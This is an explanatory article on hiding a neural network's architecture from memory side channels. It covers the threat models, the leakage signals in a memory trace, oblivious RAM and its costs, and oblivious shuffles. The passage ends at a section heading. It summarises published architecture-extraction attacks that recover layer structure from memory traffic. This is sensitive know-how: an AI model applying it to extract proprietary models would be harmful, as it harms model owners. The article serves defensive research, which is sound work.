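# Hiding a neural network's structure from memory side channels: oblivious access, address randomisation and dummy accesses

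## What does a network's memory traffic reveal?

A neural network running on a chip spends much of its time reading numbers from memory outside the chip and writing results back. Someone who watches this traffic can often work out the network's structure, including the number of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. Encrypting the numbers does not prevent this, because the order, location and timing of the accesses remain visible and depend on the structure. Engineers call such an unintended by-product a side channel. Architecture extraction means learning a network structure that its owner has not disclosed.

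The defences disguise the traffic. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic protocol studied for decades, makes any two access sequences of the same length look alike. Schemes with lower overhead keep data at secretly permuted addresses, reshuffle part of the memory while the network runs, or add dummy reads and writes to mislead an observer. Most of these defences add memory traffic, which already limits these chips' performance. A designer therefore has to decide how much disguise is worth the extra traffic, and that depends on which features of the traffic reveal the network's structure.

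### Layers, weights and feature maps

A network is a series of layers. Each layer reads an array of numbers, combines it with weights (numbers fixed by training) and writes a new array, called a feature map, for the next layer to read. *SoK*, a review of attacks on neural network hardware by Potluri and Koushanfar, separates the architecture from the parameters. The architecture is the number of layers, their types and the number of neurons in each, plus the filter sizes in image networks. The parameters are the values of the weights and biases, which can be entirely different in two networks with the same architecture.

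Much of the work on memory traffic deals with convolutional networks, which recognise images. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input map and produces an output map. A pooling layer shrinks a map and has no weights. A fully connected layer, usually near the end of the network, links every input to every output.

Such networks often run on an accelerator, also called a neural processing unit (NPU), which is a chip with a large array of arithmetic units working in parallel. Che and Wang (2022), who describe a defence for these chips in *DNNCloak*, explain that a typical accelerator cuts the feature maps and filters into small tiles and keeps partial results in an on-chip buffer. When it finishes computing a layer, it writes the output map to external memory, and the next layer reads that map back in. Much of the activity inside a layer is therefore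 hidden from anyone watching the memory traffic, and the traffic that does leave the chip is grouped by layer.

Keeping everything on the chip would remove the problem and save a great deal of energy, but the data do not fit. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that one 64-bit access to off-chip memory uses roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. They report that the weights of LLaMA-3 8B, a small language model by current standards, take up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, and those of GPT-3 take up 350 GB. Cerebras and Groq tried to build chips with enough on-chip memory to need no external memory. According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, language models soon outgrew these chips, and both companies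 had to add external memory.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption protects the contents of off-chip memory. The accelerator encrypts each block before writing it and decrypts it after reading it back, so a probe on the wires can't recover the weights or feature maps. But the accelerator must also send each block's address, and ordinary systems send it unencrypted, along with a signal that marks the access as a read or a write. Encryption also doesn't hide how much data moves or when it moves. The record of addresses, access types and times is called the memory trace.

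Most of this literature shares one threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The chip is trusted, so the attacker cannot see inside it, and data outside the chip are encrypted. However, the attacker can read the address bus, the set of wires that carries addresses to memory. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) describes a concrete case in which a model's owner lets a customer run the model on the customer's own processor but does not want to disclose its structure. The customer sees the address, type and time of every access, and also knows the network's inputs and outputs. The customer may try to learn the structure from this information but does not interfere with the run.

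Later work assumes a stronger attacker. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) allow for a hostile operating system or hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among its tenants), as well as a person with physical access to the memory. The attacker knows the chip's full design and can choose special inputs, time memory accesses precisely, and run the model any number of times on any number of devices, but cannot alter addresses or data. Unlimited runs can weaken any defence that relies on random noise, because noise that hides a fact in one run may average out over thousands.

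Researchers have watched memory buses on real machines. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) extracted fine-grained access patterns from the unencrypted address bus of a processor with a hardware enclave, an isolated area meant to keep its data confidential even from the machine's operator. In a 2025 security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD acknowledges that researchers placed a device on the memory bus of server-grade hardware and compromised the encrypted data itself. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection.

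The standard threat model does not fit every machine. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs, sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed bus to probe. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that some threat models count such memory as trusted. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) reports that a network's use of memory bandwidth can leak its structure even when addresses and data are both encrypted, and cloud hypervisors already collect that figure for each tenant. Observers can also work from cache behaviour, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions without touching the memory bus. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) survey these methods in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*.

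### Four signals in the trace

A defence need not hide every access. Che and Wang reviewed representative attacks and concluded that these used only part of the access pattern. They list four "critical leakage hints".

One signal is the read-after-write dependency, in which the chip writes to an address and later reads from it. When a trained network runs (inference), this happens as one layer finishes its output map and the next begins to use it, so it marks a boundary between layers. It can also expose branches. If a layer's output skips ahead and rejoins the chain further on, a late read of the old map shows the connection. Che and Wang point out that secretly permuting the addresses does not remove this signal, since the chip still has to read each block back from wherever it put it. Adding a few fake dependencies doesn't help much either, because there are so many real ones that a very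 large number of fakes would be needed.

The amount of memory a layer accesses, called its memory footprint, reveals the layer's dimensions. During inference, the chip only reads weights, but it writes feature maps and then reads them. An observer can use this difference to distinguish weights from feature maps and measure the size of each.

Access intensity is the number of memory accesses per unit of time. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutional layers averaged 95.25 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers 31.52. A threefold change in intensity can show where one type of layer ends and another begins, though intensity helps less in separating two consecutive convolutional layers. The exact rates are specific to their test set-up and would differ on another chip.

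The last hint is the address range of the filters. The chip stores filters at consecutive addresses, and the reads jump to a new range at each layer boundary. Address randomisation does work against this hint, because it breaks up the ranges.

Shrivastava and Sarangi sort the leakage by the quantities that an attacker can measure, which they call count, distance, time and volume:

| Quantity | What the observer measures | What it hints at |
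|---|---|---|
| Count | How often the chip reads the same byte | Number of output feature maps, since each one needs the same input again |
| Distance | Bytes accessed between a write to an address and the later read of it | Size of the layer |
| Time | Duration of the computation | Dimensions of the model |
| Volume | Bytes moved to and from off-chip memory | Number of input feature maps |

The two lists partly overlap. Read-after-write dependencies correspond to distance, footprint corresponds roughly to volume, and access intensity combines volume with time. The address ranges of filters have no counterpart among the four quantities, which measure amounts rather than locations. Count is missing from Che and Wang's list. It captures repeated reads of the same data, which are exactly when footprint and volume differ. A defence that aimed only at the four hints could therefore leave count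 measurable.

### From a trace to a list of candidates

In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh at Cornell University showed that an observer can use the memory trace of a convolutional accelerator to narrow the network down to a short list of candidate structures, even when all the data are encrypted. This result prompted the defences. Several candidates fit the same trace because different combinations of filter width, step size and padding can produce maps and filters of the same size. The number of candidates has become a common measure of protection, and a good defence makes it large.

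For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the memory trace left 24 candidate structures. After training, their first guesses were right between 46.5 and 58.8 per cent of the time, with AlexNet itself near the top of that range. SqueezeNet, a more compact network with branches and bypass connections, repeats one kind of module several times. Its trace leaves nine candidates if all the copies are assumed to have the same structure, and far more if they may differ. An attacker can reasonably assume they are the same, because designers of large networks tend to reuse building blocks.

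Before building their defence in response to the attack, Liu and colleagues repeated it on four small networks of four to eight layers. Using traces from a simulator, they found between one and eight candidate structures for each network. They add that an attacker who wants a working copy may not need the original structure, because a candidate that classifies nearly as well will do. This is a weakness of the candidate count as a measure of protection, since even a thousand candidates protect the owner poorly if most of them perform about as well as the original.

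Researchers also disagree about whether the lists from 2018 are short. Liu and colleagues describe the surviving structures as very few, but *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes the same line of attack as producing a large set, and presents that as a shortcoming. Whether a list counts as short depends largely on how much it costs to tell the candidates apart. Training 24 versions of AlexNet is only an inconvenience on modern hardware, but almost no one could afford to train 24 versions of a model that costs tens of millions of dollars. A competitor who only wants to know roughly how a rival's model works could still learn a lot from the list without training anything.

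The 2018 experiments used a custom accelerator, whose traffic is fairly clean. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, attacked an ordinary Nvidia GPU, whose traffic is noisier. GPU software may split a single convolutional layer into more than ten small programs, called kernels, and a typical network into 65 to 1,500. Caches also absorb part of the traffic before it reaches the bus. When Hu and colleagues judged each kernel by its own behaviour alone, they misidentified about 30 per cent of them. They made up for much of the noise by using statistics on which layers usually follow which, and the structures they recovered differed very little from the originals. They also used traffic between the GPU and the main processor, so their result does not rest on the memory bus alone. It is still fair evidence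 that a system's complexity is not enough to protect a network.

### The input and the structure are different secrets

A memory trace might expose the data that a user feeds into a network, or the network itself. The second risk is the serious one for a dense network, which carries out every multiplication even when the numbers are zero. Such a network reads the same weights and writes feature maps of the same size for every input, so its trace is nearly constant and reveals little about any particular input. This consistency also gives an observer a clear view of the network's structure in every run.

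*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) presents a secure accelerator that encrypts a network's inputs, weights and results. Its designers describe it as secure against memory and timing side channels because neither the access pattern nor the timing depends on the secret values. They treat the network's structure as public and do not try to hide it, so a design described as resistant to memory side channels may still reveal the structure. The prototype slows inference by about 3 per cent, partly because it does not have to disguise its memory traffic.

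Memory traffic usually does not depend on the data, but there are exceptions. Some accelerators skip zeros to save work, so the amount of traffic varies with the values. Hua, Zhang and Suh found in 2018 that such a chip's memory writes leak information about the network's weights as well as its structure. Patel and Singh observe that access patterns also depend on the data in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each fragment of text through only a few of many sub-networks.

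Owners who want to hide a network's structure usually give a financial reason. Mohammadi and colleagues repeat an estimate that training models on the scale of GPT-3 and GPT-4 costs more than $100 million, and a thief who copies the result avoids much of that expense. The structure is only part of what the money buys, but it is the easiest part to steal. Lee, Ashok and colleagues observe that a network has far too many weights for an attacker to recover them all in practice, so many attacks target the architecture, which developers often regard as core intellectual property.

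Knowing a network's structure also makes other attacks more effective, such as those using adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. When Hu and colleagues tried to cause a specific wrong answer, they succeeded 75.9 per cent of the time with the extracted structure and between 14.6 and 25.5 per cent of the time without it. Those figures are for image classifiers from 2019, and the gain for a present-day language model could be quite different.

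None of this matters to an owner who has already published the network's design. Meta has done so for its Llama models, so an observer would learn little from the trace of a Llama model running unmodified beyond which one it was. OpenAI has not disclosed the structure of GPT-4, and Patel and Singh can give only reported figures for it.

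## What does oblivious RAM hide, and at what cost?

Cryptographers developed oblivious RAM (ORAM) in the 1980s to protect software from piracy, about thirty years before the memory attacks on neural networks. An ORAM replaces each of a program's reads and writes with a set of accesses that look random to an observer. This hides most of the clues in a memory trace, including the read-after-write dependencies. It does not hide the number or timing of the accesses, which both depend on the network's structure.

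### What "oblivious" means

*Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Goldreich and Ostrovsky, 1995) calls a machine oblivious if the sequence of memory locations it accesses is equivalent for any two inputs with the same running time. Later papers usually describe a trusted client that keeps its data on an untrusted server. For a neural network, the chip corresponds to the client and the off-chip memory to the server.

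*Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk et al., 2012) gives the standard definition of a secure ORAM. Let y be a sequence of requests, each of which reads or writes one block of data, and let A(y) be the sequence of physical accesses that the ORAM makes to serve them. A(y) is random because the ORAM makes random choices. The scheme is secure if, for any two request sequences y and z of the same length, no observer with realistic computing power can tell A(y) from A(z). The scheme must also return the right data, except with negligible probability.

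Such a scheme hides from an observer which block the program requested, when it last used that block, and whether two requests were for the same block. It also hides whether each request is a read or a write, and whether the program is moving through memory in order or jumping around at random. Komargodski, Lin and colleagues express the same idea as a test in which someone who knows only the number of requests should be able to produce a fake trace that looks like the real one.

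ORAM hides most of the signals listed by Che and Wang and by Shrivastava and Sarangi. To find a read-after-write dependency, an observer must know that two accesses concern the same block, which ORAM conceals. This also hides the address ranges of the filters, the number of times the chip reads the same byte, and the distance between a write and the later read. But ORAM's security definition only compares request sequences of the same length, so a perfectly secure ORAM may still let an observer distinguish a network that makes 10 million requests from one that makes 40 million.

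The simplest way to meet the definition is to access the whole memory on every request. The chip reads each block, re-encrypts it and writes it back, changing the contents of one block if the request is a write. Every request then leaves the same trace, but with two million blocks in memory, each request takes four million block transfers.

### Path ORAM step by step

Path ORAM reduces this to at most a few hundred transfers. A controller on the chip arranges the off-chip memory as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket that holds a fixed number of blocks, and the controller fills any empty slots with dummy blocks, which look like real ones once encrypted. The controller assigns every real block to a randomly chosen leaf, and the block can be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf.

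The controller also keeps two private data structures. The position map records the leaf assigned to each block, and the stash holds the few blocks that do not currently fit in the tree. To serve a request, the controller takes four steps:

1. It looks up the block's leaf in the position map and assigns the block a new random leaf.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to the old leaf, decrypts the contents and puts the real blocks in the stash.
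3. It finds the requested block in the stash and, if the request is a write, changes the data.
4. It writes the same path back, starting at the leaf and working up to the root. It puts as many stash blocks as it can into each bucket, provided that the bucket also lies on the path to the block's assigned leaf, and fills the remaining places with dummies. It encrypts everything afresh, so an observer cannot tell which blocks have changed.

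In a tree with 2²⁰ leaves (about a million) and four blocks per bucket, a path from root to leaf has 21 buckets, one per level. To serve one request, the controller reads and rewrites all 84 blocks on the path, a total of 168 transfers. According to experiments by Stefanov and colleagues, such a tree can hold about two million real blocks. With 64-byte blocks, it stores about 128 MB of data, and the controller moves nearly 11 KB for every 64 bytes requested.

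The requested block now has a new leaf. Half the time, the path to this leaf splits at the root from the path just read, so the block can only go in the root bucket or stay in the stash. Later requests move it deeper into the tree when they read paths that overlap its new path.

For each request, the observer sees the controller read and rewrite one path. The path leads to a leaf that the controller chose at random for that block and had not yet revealed. As soon as the controller reveals the leaf, it assigns the block another one, so two requests for the same block lead to unrelated paths. *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (2017) calls this property unlinkability and identifies the reassignment as the key to Path ORAM's security. In a tree with 2ᴸ leaves, any particular series of M paths has probability (1/2ᴸ)ᴹ, whichever blocks the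 program requested.

The scheme fails if the stash overflows. Stefanov and colleagues proved that, with five blocks per bucket, the chance of needing more than R places in the stash after any given series of requests is at most 14 × 0.6002ᴿ. Their proof does not cover buckets of four blocks, but these also worked well in simulations of about 250 billion accesses. Extrapolating from the simulations, they estimate that a stash of 89 places keeps the chance of overflow below 1 in 2⁸⁰. The required size does not grow with the amount of data.

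The position map is a bigger problem for a small chip. In the example it needs 20 bits for each of two million blocks, or about 5 MB. The usual remedy is recursion, in which the controller stores the map in a second, smaller ORAM. A 64-byte block holds about 25 map entries, so the second tree holds only about 84,000 blocks, and its own map takes less than 170 KB. But every request must first access the smaller tree, which has 17 levels. That adds 136 transfers, for a total of 304.

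The controller can save some of this traffic by caching the top of the tree on the chip, because every path begins at the root and many share the next few buckets. The top ten levels of the larger tree contain 1,023 buckets and take up about 260 KB. With these levels cached, each path needs 11 buckets from off-chip memory instead of 21. The observer still sees only the lower part of a random path.

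*Constants Count* (Ren, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) describes Ring ORAM, an improved protocol that uses 2.3 to 4 times less bandwidth than Path ORAM. That reduction would still leave at least 40 of the 168 transfers in the example.

### Why the cost cannot fall much further

Each doubling of the data adds a level to the tree, so the memory traffic for a Path ORAM request grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. Goldreich and Ostrovsky had already proved that growth of this kind is unavoidable. But as Boyle and Naor pointed out in 2016, the proof covered only schemes that move whole blocks around rather than encoding the data in cleverer ways, and whose security does not depend on limits to the observer's computing power. A scheme that did not meet both conditions might have needed less traffic.

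*Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!* (Larsen and Nielsen, 2018) closed both gaps for online schemes, which must serve each request before seeing the next. If the second half of a request sequence asks for exactly the blocks that the first half wrote, the chip must return to many of the memory cells it used during the first half, because its private memory is too small to hold all the blocks. An observer can count these return visits. If another sequence caused far fewer, the observer could tell the two sequences apart, so a secure scheme must make about as many return visits even when the two halves have nothing in common. The same argument applies within each half, each quarter and so on. This gives roughly log n levels for n blocks, and each level requires its own accesses.

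The full bound grows with log(nr/m), where r is the number of bits in a block and m is the number of bits of private memory. A larger on-chip memory therefore lowers the bound, but slowly. The base-2 logarithm is about 20 when the off-chip data are a million times the size of private memory, and about 10 when they are a thousand times its size. These values indicate how the bound grows and are not exact numbers of accesses.

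The bound does not apply if the memory can do some of the computing, and most schemes of that kind achieve a lower overhead. It also assumes that requests arrive unpredictably, whereas a dense neural network makes the same requests in the same order on every run. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's bound does cover sequences known in advance, but it has the gaps that Boyle and Naor identified. A scheme designed around a network's fixed order of requests may therefore be able to achieve a lower overhead.

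Researchers have now reached the minimum possible overhead for general programs, which is proportional to log N for a memory of size N. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's original construction had an overhead proportional to the cube of log N. Path ORAM reached log N, but only for blocks above a certain size. In 2020, *OptORAMa*, by Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, presented the first scheme to reach log N without that condition, with only a constant number of private registers on the chip. It stores data in a series of hash tables, each twice as large as the one before. For each request, the scheme searches every table and puts the requested block in the smallest. It periodically merges small tables into larger ones. Merging was slow in earlier versions of this design because they had to sort the data without revealing the order. OptORAMa avoids the sorting with a faster method for moving selected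 items to the front of an array.

OptORAMa's overhead is an average over many requests. A later paper, *Oblivious RAM with Worst-Case Logarithmic Overhead*, achieves the same rate of growth for every request. Neither construction has low overhead in practice. Asharov and colleagues acknowledge that their construction has "huge constants", which increase the overhead without changing its rate of growth. Path ORAM's constants are small, so hardware designers have mostly used it or its close variants.

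### Why neural networks pay more than ordinary programs

On an ordinary processor the slowdown can be tolerable. Stefanov and colleagues cite two hardware studies that found slowdowns of between 1.2 and 5 times on many standard benchmarks. The processors used ORAM only for data missing from their on-chip caches, and most programs reuse data often enough for the caches to serve most requests.

A single access has much more overhead than those figures suggest. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel* (2014), Fletcher, Ren and colleagues simulated a processor with a 4 GB Path ORAM and three levels of recursion. To fetch one 64-byte line, the processor moved 24.2 KB, about 380 times as much data as the program requested, and waited 1,488 clock cycles, compared with 40 for ordinary memory. But the benchmark programs took only 3.35 times as long on average, because of the caches.

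Caches are much less useful for a neural network's weights, because a layer may read several megabytes of them and not need them again until the next run. On the memory system that Fletcher and colleagues simulated, reading 1 MB at full speed would take about 0.05 milliseconds. Fetching it through the ORAM, one line after another, would take about 24 milliseconds, roughly 500 times as long.

Larger blocks would help, because networks read long runs of consecutive data. If the 128 MB in the earlier example were split into 4 KB blocks, the tree would need only 15 levels, and each requested block would require 120 block transfers instead of 168. The map would also be far smaller. Even then, a chip that already spends most of its time waiting for memory would have to move about a hundred times as much data.

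Liu and colleagues rejected ORAM for this reason. They estimate that ORAM needs N log N or more accesses to read N addresses once each. An oblivious shuffle secretly permutes the data and then lets the chip read each item directly, so the number of accesses is proportional to N.

Hu and colleagues, whose attack on a GPU became known as DeepSniffer, reached the same conclusion. They put ORAM's bandwidth overhead at up to ten times and called it impractical for GPUs, which are sensitive to any loss of bandwidth. Their figure is a 2019 estimate from a short discussion of possible defences. It is far lower than the raw traffic of a basic Path ORAM, so it is a poor guide to the overhead for a particular network. But even a tenfold increase would make a network limited by memory bandwidth run about ten times slower.

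### The length and timing of a run

Even with this overhead, oblivious RAM would not hide the network's whole structure. Stefanov and colleagues state that their design, Path ORAM, like related work, does not deal with when or how often the client makes requests. The attack by Hu and colleagues relied partly on such information, including how long each GPU program ran and how much data it read and wrote. Path ORAM makes the read and write volumes equal, because every request involves both, but the total volume and the duration remain visible.

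Changes in the rate of requests also remain visible. If the threefold difference in rate between convolutional and pooling layers remained under ORAM, an observer could use it to find some layer boundaries and count the requests between them. The ORAM papers do not report how many candidate structures would be left, since they are about protecting a program's data rather than a network's design.

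The remedy is to pad runs with dummy requests until different networks produce runs of the same length at the same rate. Dummies are easy to disguise in an ORAM because they read and rewrite a random path just as real requests do. But each dummy also takes 168 transfers, as many as a real request. Making a network with 10 million requests look like one with 40 million requires 30 million dummies, so the chip moves 6.7 billion blocks to deliver 10 million useful ones.

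An option with less overhead is to round the number of requests up to the next power of two, which at most doubles the length of the run. The observer then learns only which power of two was used. There are about ten powers of two between one million and one billion, so for runs in that range the total reveals little more than three bits of information.

The number of extra accesses needed to keep a constant rate depends on how unevenly the network accesses memory. At the rates that Che and Wang measured, a network that runs convolutional layers for 80 milliseconds and pooling layers for 20 would make about 15 per cent more accesses if it kept to the convolutional layers' higher rate throughout. If the times were reversed, the number of accesses would more than double. The owner could choose a lower rate to reduce the extra accesses, but the convolutional layers would then take longer.

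Fletcher and colleagues studied this trade-off for ordinary programs. They measured leakage by counting the different timing patterns an observer could see. If there are 2ᵏ possible patterns, the timing reveals at most k bits. A processor that makes requests at one fixed rate has only one pattern, so it leaks nothing through the rate. In their simulations, a fixed gap of 300 cycles between requests made programs take 3.80 times as long as on an unprotected processor and use 8.68 times as much power. ORAM without timing protection used 5.27 times as much power as the unprotected processor.

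Their own design lets the rate change occasionally. It divides the run into periods, each longer than the last, and at the end of each period the processor picks one of four permitted rates to suit the program. With at most 16 periods there are 4¹⁶ possible patterns, so the rate can reveal at most 32 bits. Programs took 4.03 times as long as on the unprotected processor. Compared with ORAM alone, they took 20 per cent longer and used 12 per cent more power. A fixed rate needed 34 per cent more power to match that speed. On average, 34 per cent of the accesses in the flexible design were dummies. With half as many periods, the limit fell to 16 bits and programs ran about 5 per cent slower.

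When a program finishes also reveals information. Fletcher and colleagues allow for runs of up to 2⁶² clock cycles, about 150 years, so the finishing time can reveal up to 62 bits. Hiding it completely would require keeping every program running for the maximum time, which they considered unreasonable, so they let programs finish early. Rounding the finishing time up to a multiple of about one second reduces the limit to 32 bits.

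Limits of this size make sense for the problem they were studying, in which a user's secret input is at least a few kilobytes long, but these limits protect a network's structure much less. Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack left 24 candidates for AlexNet, and picking one of them takes fewer than five bits. With 32 bits of permitted leakage, an attacker could in principle distinguish more than four billion structures. A real timing pattern would probably reveal much less than this worst case, but the guarantee alone is too weak for an owner to rely on.

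Repeated runs weaken this protection further. If one run can reveal 32 bits, ten runs under different conditions might reveal 320. Fletcher and colleagues prevent this by having the processor discard its encryption key after each session, so that nobody can run the same data again. The owner of a neural network usually cannot use this method, because customers expect to run the model as often as they like.

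### Hiding the values but not the structure

Recent work shows how much a task-specific design can improve on a general-purpose ORAM, though it protects training data rather than a network's structure. In *TENNOR*, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) train networks with extremely wide output layers, such as those that choose among hundreds of thousands of labels for a document. Updating every neuron in such a layer for every training example would be slow, so an existing system called SLIDE finds a small set of relevant neurons for each example and works only on those. But because the choice of neurons depends on the example, the memory trace reveals something about the training data.

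TENNOR runs inside Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE uses hardware isolation to prevent the operating system and the machine's owner from reading its contents directly, but they may still be able to observe which parts of memory the program uses. TENNOR therefore sorts the neurons into groups and goes through all the groups in a fixed order. For each group, it finds the examples in the current batch that need those neurons and copies the neurons to them. It pads every group to the same size, so the memory accesses do not reveal how many neurons an example received. This resembles the simple scan of the whole memory, but one pass serves a batch of examples instead of a single request.

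TENNOR also has to protect the program's own bookkeeping. In the Path ORAM designs described above, the stash and position map are inside a trusted chip, where nobody can observe accesses to them. When the controller is software in a TEE, they sit in ordinary memory, and looking up a block in the stash produces an observable access pattern. Double obliviousness means accesses inside the TEE must reveal as little as accesses to the memory outside it. Programmers achieve this by scanning small tables in full and avoiding any branch or address that depends on secret data. A hardware controller with private memory does not need this extra protection.

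Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with SLIDE running on top of Path ORAM, also inside TDX. The times are for one batch of 32 training examples:

| Data set | Output neurons | SLIDE with Path ORAM | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 seconds | 248 seconds | 13.7 to 37 times |
| Amazon-Sub | 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 seconds | 696 seconds | 27 to 82.7 times |
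| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 seconds | 1,578 seconds | 157.2 to 469.9 times |

Replacing ORAM accounts for only part of the gain. The Path ORAM version ran on a single thread and searched 50 tables of neurons, while TENNOR used at least eight threads and a new search method that needs only one table. On the other hand, the Path ORAM version was not doubly oblivious, which made its task easier. TENNOR is still very slow. It takes 26 minutes per batch, so Qu and colleagues estimate that one pass through the largest data set would take 24,364 hours, or nearly three years.

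TENNOR hides the values of the training data and weights, and any memory accesses that depend on them. Its security proof treats the network's architecture, layer dimensions and number of training steps as public, and does not cover timing attacks. The proof therefore assumes that an observer may know everything an architecture extraction attack would try to find out.

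## How do shuffling, address randomisation and dummy accesses work together?

A network's memory trace is most revealing where one layer ends and the next begins. Liu and colleagues rejected ORAM as too slow and built their 2019 defence around these boundaries. Shortly before each boundary, the chip secretly rearranges a small part of its off-chip memory, so an observer cannot see exactly where the boundary falls. A permanent rearrangement of the whole memory is meant to hide what kind of data each address holds. Dummy accesses near the boundaries hide the number of real accesses there. Liu and colleagues' contribution was to combine these three existing techniques for neural networks.

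### Rearranging memory without revealing the order

A shuffle takes an array and a permutation, a rule that gives each item a new place, and produces an encrypted copy of the array in the new order. Liu and colleagues call a shuffle oblivious if the memory trace it leaves does not depend on the permutation, so someone who watches the addresses cannot learn the new order.

They give a simple example that works for any number of addresses. With eight, the chip reads addresses 0 to 7 in order and keeps the contents in its private memory. It then writes to addresses 0 to 7 in order, putting in each one the item that the permutation assigns to it. Here are two of the possible results:

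| Address | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| After one permutation | F | C | A | H | B | G | D | E |
| After another | B | E | H | D | A | C | G | F |

In both cases the observer sees eight reads followed by eight writes, all in address order. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and all of them produce this same trace. As in Path ORAM, the chip re-encrypts each item before writing it, so the observer cannot follow an item by its encrypted form.

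*The Melbourne Shuffle* (Ohrimenko, Goodrich and colleagues, 2014) defines an oblivious shuffle through a game. An adversary chooses two arrays, each with its own permutation. The shuffler secretly picks one of the two pairs, performs that shuffle, and shows the adversary the trace and the encrypted result. The adversary, who may also watch many other shuffles before and after this one, then guesses which pair was used. The shuffle is oblivious if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess more than negligibly better than chance.

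The simple shuffle's drawback is that the chip needs enough private memory for all N items. In *CacheShuffle*, Patel, Persiano and Yeo call the shuffling problem trivial when that much memory is available. It is also trivial if traffic does not matter, because the chip can read the whole array once for every item it places, keeping only the item it needs. For a million items, that would take a trillion reads.

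The usual compromise was to give every item a random number and sort the items by number, using a method whose steps do not depend on the data. This needs very little private memory, but in practice the traffic is proportional to N(log N)². *Bucket Oblivious Sort* (2020) explains that faster methods exist in theory, but nearly all practical implementations use a slower one because its constant factors are small.

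### The Melbourne shuffle

Liu and colleagues chose the Melbourne shuffle, the first oblivious shuffle that did not rely on oblivious sorting. To shuffle N items, it needs private memory proportional to √N and generates traffic proportional to N.

With a million items, the basic version works as follows:

1. The chip treats the array as 1,000 buckets of 1,000 items each, and sets aside space for 1,000 new buckets.
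2. It reads one old bucket into private memory and uses the permutation to work out which new bucket each item belongs in.
3. It writes a batch of fixed size to every new bucket. The batch contains the items that belong there, and dummies fill the remaining places. The chip repeats this for each old bucket in turn.
4. It reads each new bucket, discards the dummies, puts the real items in their final order and writes them back.

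The observer sees the chip read the buckets in order and write batches of the same size to the same places every time. The trace depends only on N, and encryption makes the dummies look like real items.

On average, an old bucket contains one item for each new bucket, but by chance it sometimes contains several. The basic version therefore gives each batch a number of places proportional to log N. For a million items, that is a few dozen places, most of which hold dummies.

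An optimised version wastes less space by distributing the items in two stages. It groups the 1,000 new buckets into about 32 chunks and first sends each item only to the right chunk. Each old bucket now has about 32 items for each chunk. This count varies much less in proportion to its average than a smaller count would, so the batches need less spare room. The second stage moves each item to the right bucket within its chunk. This version achieves traffic proportional to N with private memory proportional to √N.

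One round of distribution cannot produce every permutation. For example, to leave every item in place, the chip would have to send all 1,000 items from an old bucket to the same new bucket, and the batch would overflow. The chip therefore carries out the whole process twice, first to put the items in a random order and then to move them from that order to the required one. Ohrimenko and colleagues proved that this makes the chance of an overflow negligible for any permutation.

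Private memory proportional to √N is a modest requirement. For a billion two-byte weights, √N is about 32,000 items, or 63 KB, and the shuffle needs a small multiple of that. *Oblivious Stash Shuffle* (2017) describes a later, similar method that assigns items to random buckets and then shuffles each bucket.

### Total traffic compared with ORAM

If a network uses each of N items once, the total traffic is that of the shuffle plus N direct accesses. This total is proportional to N, whereas ORAM's is at least of order N log N, which is why Liu and colleagues preferred the shuffle.

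The growth rates alone are a weak argument because they leave out the constants. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Melbourne shuffle moves about 18N blocks, or 19N including the network's own use of each block. For two million blocks, log N is about 21, so N log N is hardly any larger. The real difference comes from the constants in practical ORAMs, which are also large. The Path ORAM in the earlier example moves 168 blocks for each request, not counting the extra tree for its position map.

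| Method | Private memory | Block transfers to use each of N blocks once |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shuffle | All N blocks | 3N |
| Patel and colleagues' shuffle | Order √N | About 5N |
| Melbourne shuffle | Order √N | About 19N |
| Path ORAM with two million blocks | Stash and position map | 168N |

A shuffle must move at least 2N blocks, since the chip has to read and write each of the N blocks at least once. The simple shuffle moves exactly 2N, and the network's own accesses bring its total to 3N. Liu and colleagues shuffle windows of at most a few hundred values, which fit in a typical accelerator's on-chip buffer, so the Melbourne shuffle's small memory requirement is not much of an advantage there.

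A shuffle gives a weaker guarantee than ORAM, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It hides where each item has gone, but if the chip reads an item twice, the observer sees the same address twice. An ORAM prevents this by repeatedly moving items, and many ORAM designs use a periodic shuffle to do so. The weakness matters little for weights that the chip reads once per run, but it matters more on an accelerator that rereads the same input map for each output map.

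### A window around each boundary

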